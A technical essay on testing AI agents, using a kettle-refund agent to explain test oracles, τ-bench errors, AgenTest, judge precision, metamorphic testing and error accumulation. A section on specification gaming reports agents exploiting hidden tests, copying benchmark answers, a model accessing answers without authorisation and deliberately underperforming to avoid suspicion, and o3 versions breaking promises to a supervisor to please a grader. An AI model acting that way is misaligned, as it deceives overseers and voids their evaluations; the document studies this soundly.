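The two designs can overlap. In one of Anthropic's own workflow patterns, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance and hands them to other models. The outer code is fixed, but the model determines part of the path. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) separates who carries out each activity from who directs the whole process. A person, a rule-based system or an agent can fill either role. A rule-based process might therefore contain an agent at step four, and a tester could check the outer process branch by branch while testing step four as an agent.

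### Five systems and their labels

The table applies the four properties to five kinds of product.

| System | Goal orientation | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted refund bot | None; only its programmer had a goal | Runs unattended, but people chose every step | Only the branches people wrote | Fixed actions, including payments |
| Fraud classifier | None; it returns a label | No steps to choose | None until developers retrain it | None; other code acts on its score |
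| Chatbot without tools | Partial; it works on a request within the conversation | Chooses words, while the user decides what to do with them | Responds to each new message | None |
| Fixed workflow that calls a model | Partial; the code's author split the goal into steps | Runs unattended, but the model decides only within a step or between written branches | Within a step or between written branches | At points fixed by the code |
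| Auto-GPT-style agent | Strong | Chooses every command; human approval is optional | Strong, though it can get stuck in loops | Chosen by the model |

The scripted bot can move money but can't choose what to do. The chatbot can write a different answer to every customer, but it can't act on those answers. If a developer gives it a payment tool and runs it in a loop, it moves most of the way to the bottom row without any change to the model.

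Product names are a poor guide to these differences. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, describes "agent washing", in which vendors rename assistants, RPA products and chatbots without adding substantial agentic capabilities. It estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are genuine. That number depends on what Gartner counts as agentic, and the disagreements above show that this can vary widely. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, warns that the term "agentic AI" now covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows, which can leave buyers with the wrong capabilities and risks they didn't account for.

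Even careful lists of AI agents include products that depend heavily on their users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) includes a deployed product only if it meets all its criteria for agency, but its threshold corresponds to the second level of an autonomy scale, where the user and agent plan and carry out the work together.

Mislabelling can also go the other way, as when a product sold as plain RPA contains a block that calls an agent. This is worse than a script sold as an agent, because the team may run each test once, see it pass and stop testing. A company that buys the mislabelled script will probably waste some money on unnecessary tests.

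### Five mismatches with classical testing

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) collected research on validating agentic systems and sorted it by topic. They searched five databases for work from January 2019 to March 2026 and found 4,767 separate records. One reviewer screened these, added 49 candidates from citations and informal sources, and kept 262 papers.

Mirto and colleagues also describe five mismatches between the assumptions of classical testing and the behaviour of agents. The list is their synthesis of the literature and doesn't follow from the paper counts. The last column below links each mismatch to the four properties, which is an interpretation, since they define agentic systems by memory across steps, action on an environment, and behaviour that unfolds as a trajectory.

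| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What happens with an agent | Main properties behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or an equivalent result | Runs from one starting state can take different paths | Autonomy, adaptivity |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, plus some integration tests, support claims about the whole | Failures come from the way model, memory, tools and people combine | Autonomy, tool use |
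| Specification | People can write requirements as explicit conditions | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context | Goal orientation |
| Environment | Stable stand-ins can represent operating conditions | Outside services, data and human responses keep changing | Tool use, adaptivity |
| Time | Testers can establish correctness before release | Behaviour can drift with memory, updates and changing workflows | Adaptivity, especially across runs |

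A chatbot's answers also vary, so agency isn't the only source of the determinacy mismatch, but in an agent a small early variation can change everything that follows. If the refund desk searches the policy first in one run and tries the payment first in another, it receives different results and then makes different choices.

The kettle refund illustrates the decomposition mismatch. The first payment attempt failed even though the order database, the model and the payment service each worked correctly and would have passed tests in isolation.

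Mirto and colleagues argue that a system with just one of the four agentic properties can require testing of whole trajectories, provided its actions have real consequences. Their example is a fixed pipeline that extracts clinical findings, rates their urgency and drafts a note. An extraction error passes undetected into the later stages, and the pipeline cannot go back and correct it.

Researchers have worked most on behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its task and chooses sensible actions, which is the main subject of 105 of the 262 papers. Only 14 mainly concern validity over time, meaning whether a test result still holds after the system or its surroundings change. The rest cover safety (61), groups of agents (47) and regulation (35). A second reviewer independently classified all the papers and put 10 under validity over time, so that category is the smallest by either count.

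The gap between papers on behaviour and papers on validity over time has also grown. Before 2025, 14 papers concern behaviour and 7 concern validity over time, compared with 91 and 7 from 2025 onward. The systems studied may partly explain this. Mirto and colleagues recorded persistent memory in only 40 papers, and no adaptation of the system in 209. Researchers have less reason to ask how an agent will behave in six months if it starts fresh every time.

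These numbers measure how much researchers have written. Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so 105 papers on behaviour don't show that anyone has solved the problem of testing it. A single reviewer excluded papers, and nobody checked those decisions. The corpus also includes papers on autonomous vehicles and other systems without language models.

### Which of these problems are old

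A control engineer might find the list familiar. An autopilot acts on an environment that responds, so its engineers have long tested aircraft and controller together in simulation. Distributed software behaves differently from run to run when messages arrive in a different order, as in the race between two refund requests. Engineers also inject faults and monitor systems in operation. Mirto and colleagues concede much of this, writing that several of the limitations "are not new" and that agents largely share the environment mismatch with software that controls physical equipment.

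*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) makes a similar case from a machine learning perspective. It compares agents with traditional AI models and concludes that both become unreliable in operation for the same basic reason, which is that an unpredictable environment produces inputs unlike those in training. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs should therefore remain useful for agents. That seems right, but the argument leaves out much of what makes agents hard to test. For the sake of analysis, the paper assumes that the system passed its tests perfectly before release, that its tools and infrastructure work, and that nobody attacks it. It also measures reliability by task success alone, which would miss an agent that reached the right result by unacceptable means.

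Mirto and colleagues identify three things that are new in agents or worse than before. One is open-ended action combined with planning that varies by chance. Nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories, so any test oracle will be partial. There may also be no clear standard for which action is right. Go has more possible games than anyone could list, but its rules define every legal move and the final position shows who won. A refund agent, by contrast, might offer a replacement, ask for a photograph, or apologise and wait, and the shop's policy may not settle which of these was right.

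Agents also depend on natural language as an interface. Ordinary programs exchange data in formats that other code can check. The refund agent reads this policy from a database: "Faulty goods are refundable for 60 days." If a manager changes it to "Faulty goods are normally refundable for 60 days," the tool still returns text, so every format check passes, but the model may start to refuse some refunds or ask for more evidence. The policy's wording is part of the interface between the database and the agent, yet the manager can change it without anyone having to run a test.

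The last property is changeable memory, which makes an agent's behaviour depend on its history. Older software stores data too, but programmers normally decide which stored values affect which decisions. After the kettle refund, an agent with persistent memory might save the note "Order prices leave out vouchers, so refund 10% less." This was true of one customer, but if the harness adds the note to the input for later runs, the agent could underpay customers who never had a voucher, even though its model, code and tools have not changed since it passed the test.

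## How a goal changes what counts as correct

The shop's 30-day rule gave one expected result for every return. If the shop instead tells an agent to "resolve the customer's complaint", the tester can no longer write one expected result beside each input. A refund of £30.60 would resolve the complaint about the leaking kettle, but so might a new kettle, a repair, or a voucher the customer was glad to take.

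### The oracle problem

Testers met this difficulty long before agents existed. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the right answer is too hard in practice. People often write programs because they don't know the answer. If a program calculates a number nobody has calculated before, nobody can tell by looking whether the number is right.

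*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys test oracles, which are ways to tell whether a program has behaved correctly. Some oracles come from a formal specification, and testers derive others from existing material, such as an earlier version of the program. A few kinds of failure, such as crashes, are wrong in almost any program, so testers can detect them without a specification. Otherwise a person has to judge the behaviour. Only 56 of the 694 publications the survey collected dealt with that last case.

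The survey also defines two ways an oracle can be wrong, by comparing it with an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle lets bugs through, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete.

A goal makes both errors more likely. An oracle with a single expected answer will reject some good runs because many outcomes are acceptable. An oracle built from the written policy will accept some bad ones because people never write down much of what they forbid. The shop's policy doesn't explicitly forbid refunding a stranger's order, reading out a customer's address, or claiming that a manager has approved something when no manager has, though a human clerk would know not to do these things.

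People may also disagree about the right outcome. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users can differ on what is correct. The shop's finance team might prefer to replace the kettle, while the kettle's owner wants a refund. Someone has to decide which outcome is correct before a tester can score either one.

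### Three oracles for one refund

Suppose a tester runs the kettle complaint many times and picks five runs to judge. For each run, the tester could check the final state of the database, apply rules to the full trajectory, or use another language model to evaluate the run.

| What the agent did | Final database state | Rules applied to the trajectory | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
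| Checked the order and the policy, refunded £30.60 | Accepts | Accept | Accepts |
| Guessed the policy, refunded £30.60 | Accepts, wrongly | Reject, if a rule requires the policy search | May notice |
| Sent a new kettle, which the customer had agreed to | Rejects, wrongly | Accept | Accepts |
| Refunded £30.60 but promised the customer £34.00 | Accepts, wrongly | Accept, wrongly, if the rules cover only tool calls | Likely to notice |
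| Refunded £30.60 at the request of somebody who didn't own the order | Accepts, wrongly | Reject, if somebody thought to write an ownership rule | May notice |

Checking the final state takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same state. *τ-Bench*, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents with retail and airline versions, works this way. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent has to talk to the customer, use tools to read and change a database, and follow a written policy. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the goal state the benchmark's developers specified.

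This check can't detect when an agent reaches a good result by unacceptable means. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents that had to follow a policy document while managing code repositories and online shops. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

The trajectory contains the missing evidence, but the tester still has to supply the rules for judging it. Requiring each run to match one reference sequence would be a poor rule, because an agent that searched the policy before looking up the order would fail for no good reason. It is better to check separate conditions, such as whether a policy search comes before any payment. Code can easily check tool calls this way, but the promise of £34.00 is harder to check because the agent might have written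 "you'll get back everything the kettle cost". Even a perfect check covers only the trajectories that occurred during the test.

A language model can interpret that sentence and accept the new kettle without anyone having listed replacements in advance. However, as a test oracle, it is sometimes wrong and may give a different verdict on a second reading.

### When the answer key is wrong

An expected state is useful only if it is correct. Researchers had used the 50-task airline version of τ-bench to compare agents for more than a year before *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported problems with it. *SABER* found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected version reports that some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some tasks were ambiguous,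 and others requested actions that were impossible because they referred to past dates.

An agent that did everything right but was marked wrong on all 24 faulty tasks would score 52%. The worst faults are answer keys that contradict the policy, such as one that requires the agent to cancel a flight the policy forbids it to cancel. The check then fails an agent that follows the policy and passes one that breaks it.

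Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks separately and found 25 faulty ones. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. Twenty tasks were faulty in both audits, so the results match on 41 of the 50.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed their 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. (Pass^5 is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all five runs.) Part of that rise was expected, because the audit began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises the average whatever caused the failures. But the auditors also checked each task by hand, and a separate team found most of the same faults.

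Even with a corrected key, a single score can hide how an agent fails. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A shop would want to know that before letting either model issue refunds. Pass^5 hides this difference because it counts an improper refund the same as a missed one.

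### AgenTest and the rules nobody wrote down

Suppose Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's booking. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card, leaves the database in a valid state and reports success. The agent's instructions require it to identify the user, and its tool requires a booking number, but neither requires that the booking belong to the user.

The kettle refund had the same problem. The order record didn't list an owner, so the agent issued the refund without any evidence that the person requesting it had bought the kettle.

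*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the booking example to introduce AgenTest, a system that tries to find and test such rules. The paper applies the system to the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

AgenTest first has a language model extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. The model also proposes rules that a business of that kind would normally expect, for example that customers can change only their own bookings. AgenTest then merges duplicates and drops proposed rules that no test could check. One discarded rule required every passenger to be "eligible to travel", but the airline's data has no field for eligibility. The process left 369 rules.

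A single rule can cover several situations, so AgenTest splits it into separate tests. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if it is a business flight, or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. Each condition gives one test in which the agent may cancel. In two more tests the agent must not cancel, because the first three conditions are false and the customer has either no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason. All four conditions have to be false in these two tests, since a customer who booked last week could still be allowed to cancel a business flight.

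AgenTest writes each situation in the Given-When-Then format, which software developers already use to describe expected behaviour. For the refund agent, a specification might read:

- **Given** that order 5127 belongs to Bob and the person writing is Alice
- **When** Alice asks for a refund on order 5127
- **Then** the agent must not issue the refund

To run such a test, AgenTest searches the database for records that satisfy the "Given" line and alters a record if none does. It then gives a simulated customer an identity, a goal and the facts that customer would know. In an ownership test, the simulated customer gets the booking number but none of the owner's private information.

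In the first round of tests, the simulated customer simply makes the request. In the next two rounds, it follows strategies from a library of 67. It might agree to a change before the agent has listed the details, narrowly miss an eligibility condition, or keep making requests after the agent has transferred the case to a person.

AgenTest sets the conditions for passing before each run and checks them against the messages, tool calls and database changes. Ordinary code checks structured facts, such as who owns a booking or which call came first. A language model judges the rest and must quote the trajectory to support its verdict. If the quotations don't match the trajectory, that condition remains undecided.

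The 369 rules became 551 specifications, and human reviewers judged 88% of them correct. AgenTest could build tests for 504 of the 551, and three rounds of testing produced 1,512 conversations per model. The baselines were τ²-bench's own tasks and two other test generators, IntellAgent and MANTRA. People reviewed every AgenTest run and every violation that a baseline reported. The counts below include only confirmed violations.

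| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications violated, found by AgenTest | 89 | 121 |
| Found by all three baselines together | 26 | 49 |
| Found only by AgenTest | 83 | 97 |
| Found only by a baseline | 20 | 25 |
| AgenTest's finds where the rule was unwritten | 45 | 44 |
| Buggy runs that the final state can't reveal | 60% | 59% |

AgenTest found 3.4 times as many violated specifications as the baselines combined on DeepSeek's model, and 2.5 times as many on Qwen's. Only AgenTest caught agents acting on another customer's records, which violated 9 specifications on DeepSeek's model and 10 on Qwen's. Task-based tests rarely include a customer who asks about somebody else's booking.

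With DeepSeek's model, a test suite that checks only the final state of the database would pass 60% of the buggy runs. These include the 42% that left the database unchanged. The others ended in a state that a correct run could also have produced, as when an agent made a change without first getting an explicit yes.

Plain requests revealed 6 of the 89 specifications that DeepSeek's model violated. Most of the other violations appeared only when the customer was awkward, hasty or close to the limit of a rule. AgenTest chose strategies partly by what had worked before, but random selection still found 84, so having the strategies mattered far more than how they were chosen.

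The comparison somewhat favours AgenTest because it counts bugs in units of AgenTest's own specifications, IntellAgent couldn't run on the telecom agent, and MANTRA sends one message instead of holding a conversation. But on the airline and retail agents alone, AgenTest found 64 violated specifications against IntellAgent's 20 with DeepSeek's model, and 89 against 41 with Qwen's. Most of the bugs AgenTest missed came from long conversations that combined several requests, whereas it tests one specification at a time. It also needs a database testers can reset, which many companies' live systems don't offer.

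Quan and colleagues count the behaviour as a defect of the agent as a whole because the business wouldn't accept it, even though nobody gave the agent a rule against it. Fixing the defect may not require changing the model. If `issue_refund` rejected requests from anyone but the order's owner, Alice could not get Bob's order refunded, however persuasive she was.

The generated rules need review too. Of the 66 incorrect specifications, 30 had no support in their source and 19 contradicted the instructions or tool documentation. One incorrect rule forbade duplicate items, which the exchange tool explicitly allows. The shop could mistakenly change a correct agent if it treated such a list as policy without reading it.

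### How often model judges are wrong

A judge that looks for violations can be measured by precision, the share of its reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real violations that it reports. On DeepSeek's model, AgenTest's combination of code and model reported 195 violations, and the reviewers confirmed 161, a precision of 82.6%. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' on 97.6% of runs, but violations were rare enough that a judge that approved every run would have matched them on almost 90%.

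The judges in the three baselines had precisions of 5.7%, 25.0% and 46.5%. These aren't pure error rates, partly because the benchmark's own check reports failed tasks, and an agent can fail a task without breaking a business rule.

Kirgis and colleagues tested two models on a different job, finding the faulty tasks in τ-bench. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that human auditors had listed, for a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the auditors' 25, for a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%. Either model could produce a good shortlist for a person to check, but a team that deleted every flagged task would lose about ten sound ones.

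The human list isn't perfect either. Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 40 of the 50 tasks, and the two published audits matched each other on 41, so some of a judge's apparent errors may be cases where careful people would also disagree.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 95% of bad refund conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 20 of 1,000 conversations are bad, it will flag 19 of those and 49 of the 980 good ones, so only 28% of its flags will be correct. If 500 of the 1,000 are bad, it will flag 475 bad conversations and 25 good ones, so 95% of its flags will be correct. A team that measures its judge on a test set full of violations will therefore find higher precision than the judge will have in ordinary use, where violations are rarer.

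Letting the judge look things up may help. Long, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *LOGICHUNTER*, built a judge that could consult documentation, inspect source code and run small programs before deciding whether a failure was a real bug. Its precision was 91%, against 29% for the best judge that used only the material it was given. They were testing the software libraries developers use to build agents, where a bug is easier to demonstrate than bad customer service. But the refund desk could also let its judge query the payment record instead of relying on the agent's claim that it paid.

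### Passing the check without doing the job

In specification gaming, an agent satisfies the check but not the intention behind it. Suppose the shop counts a complaint as resolved when the customer doesn't write again within seven days. An agent could do well on this measure by telling every customer that refunds take ten days. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If developers trained it to raise the number of resolved complaints, they would strengthen whatever behaviour raised that number.

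METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. In its intermediate submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

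Other agents have found easier shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that were supposed to research factual questions but instead copied the benchmark's answers from a public site. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, agents read a later version of the code in the project's history. All of these runs would pass a check of the final answer, but someone reading the trajectories could see what had happened.

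Such an agent may not give itself away with an implausibly good score. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, describes a run in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether training can make passing the check itself a model's goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or it might learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, so ordinary tests cannot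 distinguish them.

The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

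The swap matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes something might infer that users like it too. A change in its behaviour could still be an attempt to serve users. Making the grader's preference conflict with someone else's rules out that explanation.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it would fail if it kept the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

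| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which the model could finish only by falsifying regulatory reports, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

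These versions of o3 are not the product that OpenAI released, and the trend was clear on only two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The method also wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader on three of four evaluations when the researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please users. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a difference of 78 points, which grew during the kind of training that AI companies are expanding.

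Reward-seeking makes a passed test less informative. Suppose the shop adds an ownership rule to its tests and the refund agent starts to obey the rule. If the agent resembles the late version of o3, the result shows that it obeys the rule when it believes a grader wants it to, but is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody will grade the conversation.

### Metamorphic testing

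Testers who don't know the correct result can sometimes check how two results relate instead. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same value for sin(1.3) and sin(π − 1.3), because the two must be equal. This is called metamorphic testing, and the rule connecting the results is a metamorphic relation. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names metamorphic testing as one of the two most influential kinds of partial oracle, along with differential testing, which compares different programs on the same input.

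A useful relation for the refund agent is that rewording a complaint shouldn't change the refund. The original message was "The kettle from order 5127 leaks. I'd like my money back." A tester could reset the database and send "Can I get a refund on order 5127? The kettle is leaking." The tester can require both messages to lead to the same refund without deciding what the right refund is.

An agent can also give different results for identical messages, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the wording matters. The tester might run each version 20 times. If the first wording leads to a refund in 19 runs and the second in 11, the wording probably affects the outcome, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

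Rabanser and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 15 models, with five rewordings of each task. Many models were still sensitive to how instructions were worded, even though most handled deliberate tool failures well. The experiment used an answer key to score each run, but a shop that only compared refunds could apply the relation to thousands of unlabelled past complaints.

The rewording has to preserve the meaning, so somebody has to check the pairs. If a complaint is reworded as "My kettle drips a little", for example, the agent might reasonably ask for a photograph. Checking the pairs is usually easier than deciding the right outcome of each complaint.

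An agent that makes the same mistake under both wordings will pass the test. For example, if it never checks who owns an order, it will refund Alice for Bob's kettle either way. A tester could catch this with another relation, which requires the agent to refuse a stranger a refund it would give the owner, but someone must first think of the ownership rule.

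## How self-chosen steps create untested paths and accumulated errors

A programmer wrote every step and branch of the rule-based refund desk, so a tester can find the possible paths by reading the code. The refund agent chooses its steps as it runs. For the kettle, it looked up the order, searched the policy and tried twice to pay. No programmer specified that sequence in advance, and another run might follow a different one.

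Ordinary programs can also have many paths, and a loop can make the number unlimited, so testers rarely tried to run them all. Instead, they used branch coverage, which shows whether the tests took each decision both ways. This works because each decision has its own line of code, but an agent's choice of tool does not, since the model runs the same arithmetic whichever tool it picks.

### Counting the paths

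With three tools, a run of four calls can follow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences of tool names. With ten tools and eight calls, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences. At one test a minute, trying each of these once would take about 190 years. These counts leave out the arguments. For a £34 kettle, `issue_refund` could take 3,400 amounts, from 1p to the full price.

An agent will never produce most of these sequences. A capable model is unlikely, for example, to search the policy eight times and then stop. But testers don't know in advance which sequences will occur, and a harmful one may be rare. Suppose one complaint in 5,000 leads the agent to pay before reading the policy. At a shop with 50,000 complaints a year, this would happen about ten times a year, but a test of 500 conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it.

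Code coverage does not reveal the gap. Two runs are enough to take every branch of the simple agent loop described earlier and bring coverage to 100%. One is the kettle refund, in which every call is valid and the last output is a message. In the other, the model keeps calling a nonexistent tool until it reaches the turn limit. Coverage would also be 100% if the agent had refunded Alice for Bob's order in the first run, because it would have executed the same lines. Coverage is still useful for finding parts of the harness that no test has run.

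### Coverage of trajectories

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that testers should instead measure coverage of behaviour, such as patterns of tool use, whole trajectories, memory states and effects on the environment. No widely accepted measure exists yet. Teams rely on their own judgement about edge cases, or they sample trajectories and set an acceptable failure rate.

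Testers can make the problem smaller by counting moves between steps rather than whole sequences. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups similar steps from logged runs into clusters. A team can then treat each cluster as a state and each run as a series of moves between states. Dar built Taxi for debugging and monitoring, but teams could also use these states and moves to measure test coverage.

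For the refund agent, the simplest map has a start, an end and one state for each tool. From the start or from any tool, the agent can move to any of the three tools or to the end, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible moves. The agent made five of them, or 31%, in the kettle refund. An agent with ten tools has 11 × 11 = 121 possible moves, which a team could realistically test.

A map this simple can't distinguish a run that pays twice from one that retries a rejected payment, unless rejected and completed payments are separate states. Full coverage is also the wrong target, since the agent should never make some of the moves, such as going straight from the start to a payment. Testers can't force an agent to make a particular move, but they can write a complaint that might prompt that move, or give the model a saved history from the middle of a run and let it choose the next call. Dar adds that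 the clusters may be wrong, and that an old map may fit new behaviour badly.

### An ordering assertion for the refund agent

A tester who can't list the acceptable paths can still write down what they must have in common. An ordering assertion requires certain calls to come before others and leaves the remaining steps free. For the refund agent, it could look like this:

```
for each call p to issue_refund in the trajectory:
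    require: an earlier get_order(p.order_id) returned an order
    require: an earlier search_policy returned a result
    if p succeeded:
        require: no earlier issue_refund for p.order_id succeeded
```

The kettle refund passes because both payment attempts came after the order lookup and the policy search. The first attempt failed, so the second was not a double payment. The agent would also pass if it searched the policy before looking up the order, or if it looked up the order three times. It would fail if it guessed the policy, even if it paid the right amount.

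Of the 81 four-call sequences, 65 include at least one attempt to pay. Assuming that every lookup and search succeeds and concerns the same order, the first two requirements reject 53 of those 65 and allow 12, so the tester doesn't have to list the sequences to judge them.

The assertion still has gaps. An agent that never pays anyone would always pass, so the tester also needs to check that customers who are owed money get it. An irrelevant search, such as one for "opening hours", would satisfy the second requirement. A payment that times out may still have gone through, so the third requirement is safe only if the code counts a timeout as a possible success.

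Few teams seem to write such checks. Developers can inspect trajectories in monitoring products such as LangSmith, but Huo and colleagues report that these products are usually separate from the test suite, so what people notice there rarely becomes an automated test. In the approach Dar describes, once a team understands a bug, such as an agent skipping a required tool, it writes a check that fails if the pattern reappears in the logs.

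### The chance of getting every step right

Long paths also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task succeeds only if every step is right, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

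Runs of this length are common. According to Huo and colleagues, agents that resolve issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps.

Errors don't accumulate this way in the fraud model. If it is 99% accurate and classifies 100 claims, it will get about one wrong, and that error won't affect the other predictions. An agent that gets one step wrong in a 100-step task may fail the whole task, even if the other 99 steps were right.

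### When one mistake leads to more

The *p*ⁿ formula assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. Research on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions, shows how bad the results can get when it does.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on how much worse such a program can do than the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it. Suppose the program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over *T* steps, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most on the order of *T*²ε, and never by more than *T*.

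One factor of *T* arises because the program can make its first mistake at any of *T* steps. The chance at each step is about ε, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is roughly *T*ε. The other factor arises because a mistake can put the program in a situation the expert never encountered, so its training data contain no example of what to do there. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong, and there may be nearly *T* of those. Multiplying *T*ε by *T* gives *T*²ε.

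The next table gives the expected number of wrong steps when ε is 1%. The middle column is for inputs that are fixed in advance, and the last column is for the case where every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

| Steps | Fixed inputs | Worst case when actions determine inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps doubles the number in the middle column and more than triples the number in the last. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that the bound is tight, so some tasks do come close to this worst case.

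The fraud model belongs in the middle column, so its error rate on held-out claims applies to any number of similar claims. But the refund agent's outputs become part of its later inputs. If the agent miscounts and writes "delivered 91 days ago", that sentence stays in the history. The agent may then refuse the refund, tell the customer the deadline has passed and turn down their objection, all of which would be reasonable if the count were correct.

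This limits what a team can learn from testing steps one at a time. Suppose the team takes 1,000 conversations that clerks handled well, cuts each one off at a random point and checks whether the agent chooses the clerk's next step. A score of 99% estimates ε only for situations that good clerks get into. It is weak evidence of how the agent will act after it has miscounted the days. To test that, the team has to let the agent continue on its own path or start it from histories that contain a mistake.

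### Why neither formula is a forecast

DAgger, a training method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, deals with the same problem by collecting examples of those situations. The program runs on its own, an expert labels the correct action for each situation it reached, and developers add these labelled examples to its training data. With DAgger, the bound in *How To Guide Your Learner* has μ*T* in place of *T*², where μ is roughly the number of steps lost to one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake takes two steps to put right, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds about 2 lost steps, compared with 37 in the table. If a mistake ruins everything after it, μ is close to *T* and the advantage disappears.

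How far errors accumulate therefore depends heavily on how easily an agent can recover from its mistakes. Language-model agents often do recover, as the refund agent did when the payment service rejected its first attempt. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to these improvements, since it trains a model on situations that the model's own actions produced.

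The *p*ⁿ formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole run fail, and the Ross–Bagnell bound describes the worst case for a program trained only on an expert's path. An agent that repairs its mistakes can do far better than either would imply. But it can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice, such as an overpayment that the payment service accepts. Huo and colleagues write that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. They also cite a study of 120 trajectories from coding agents, in which some agents ignored the results of their tools or repeated the same action in a loop.

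### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on how agents handle long tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The headline horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This time indicates how hard a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

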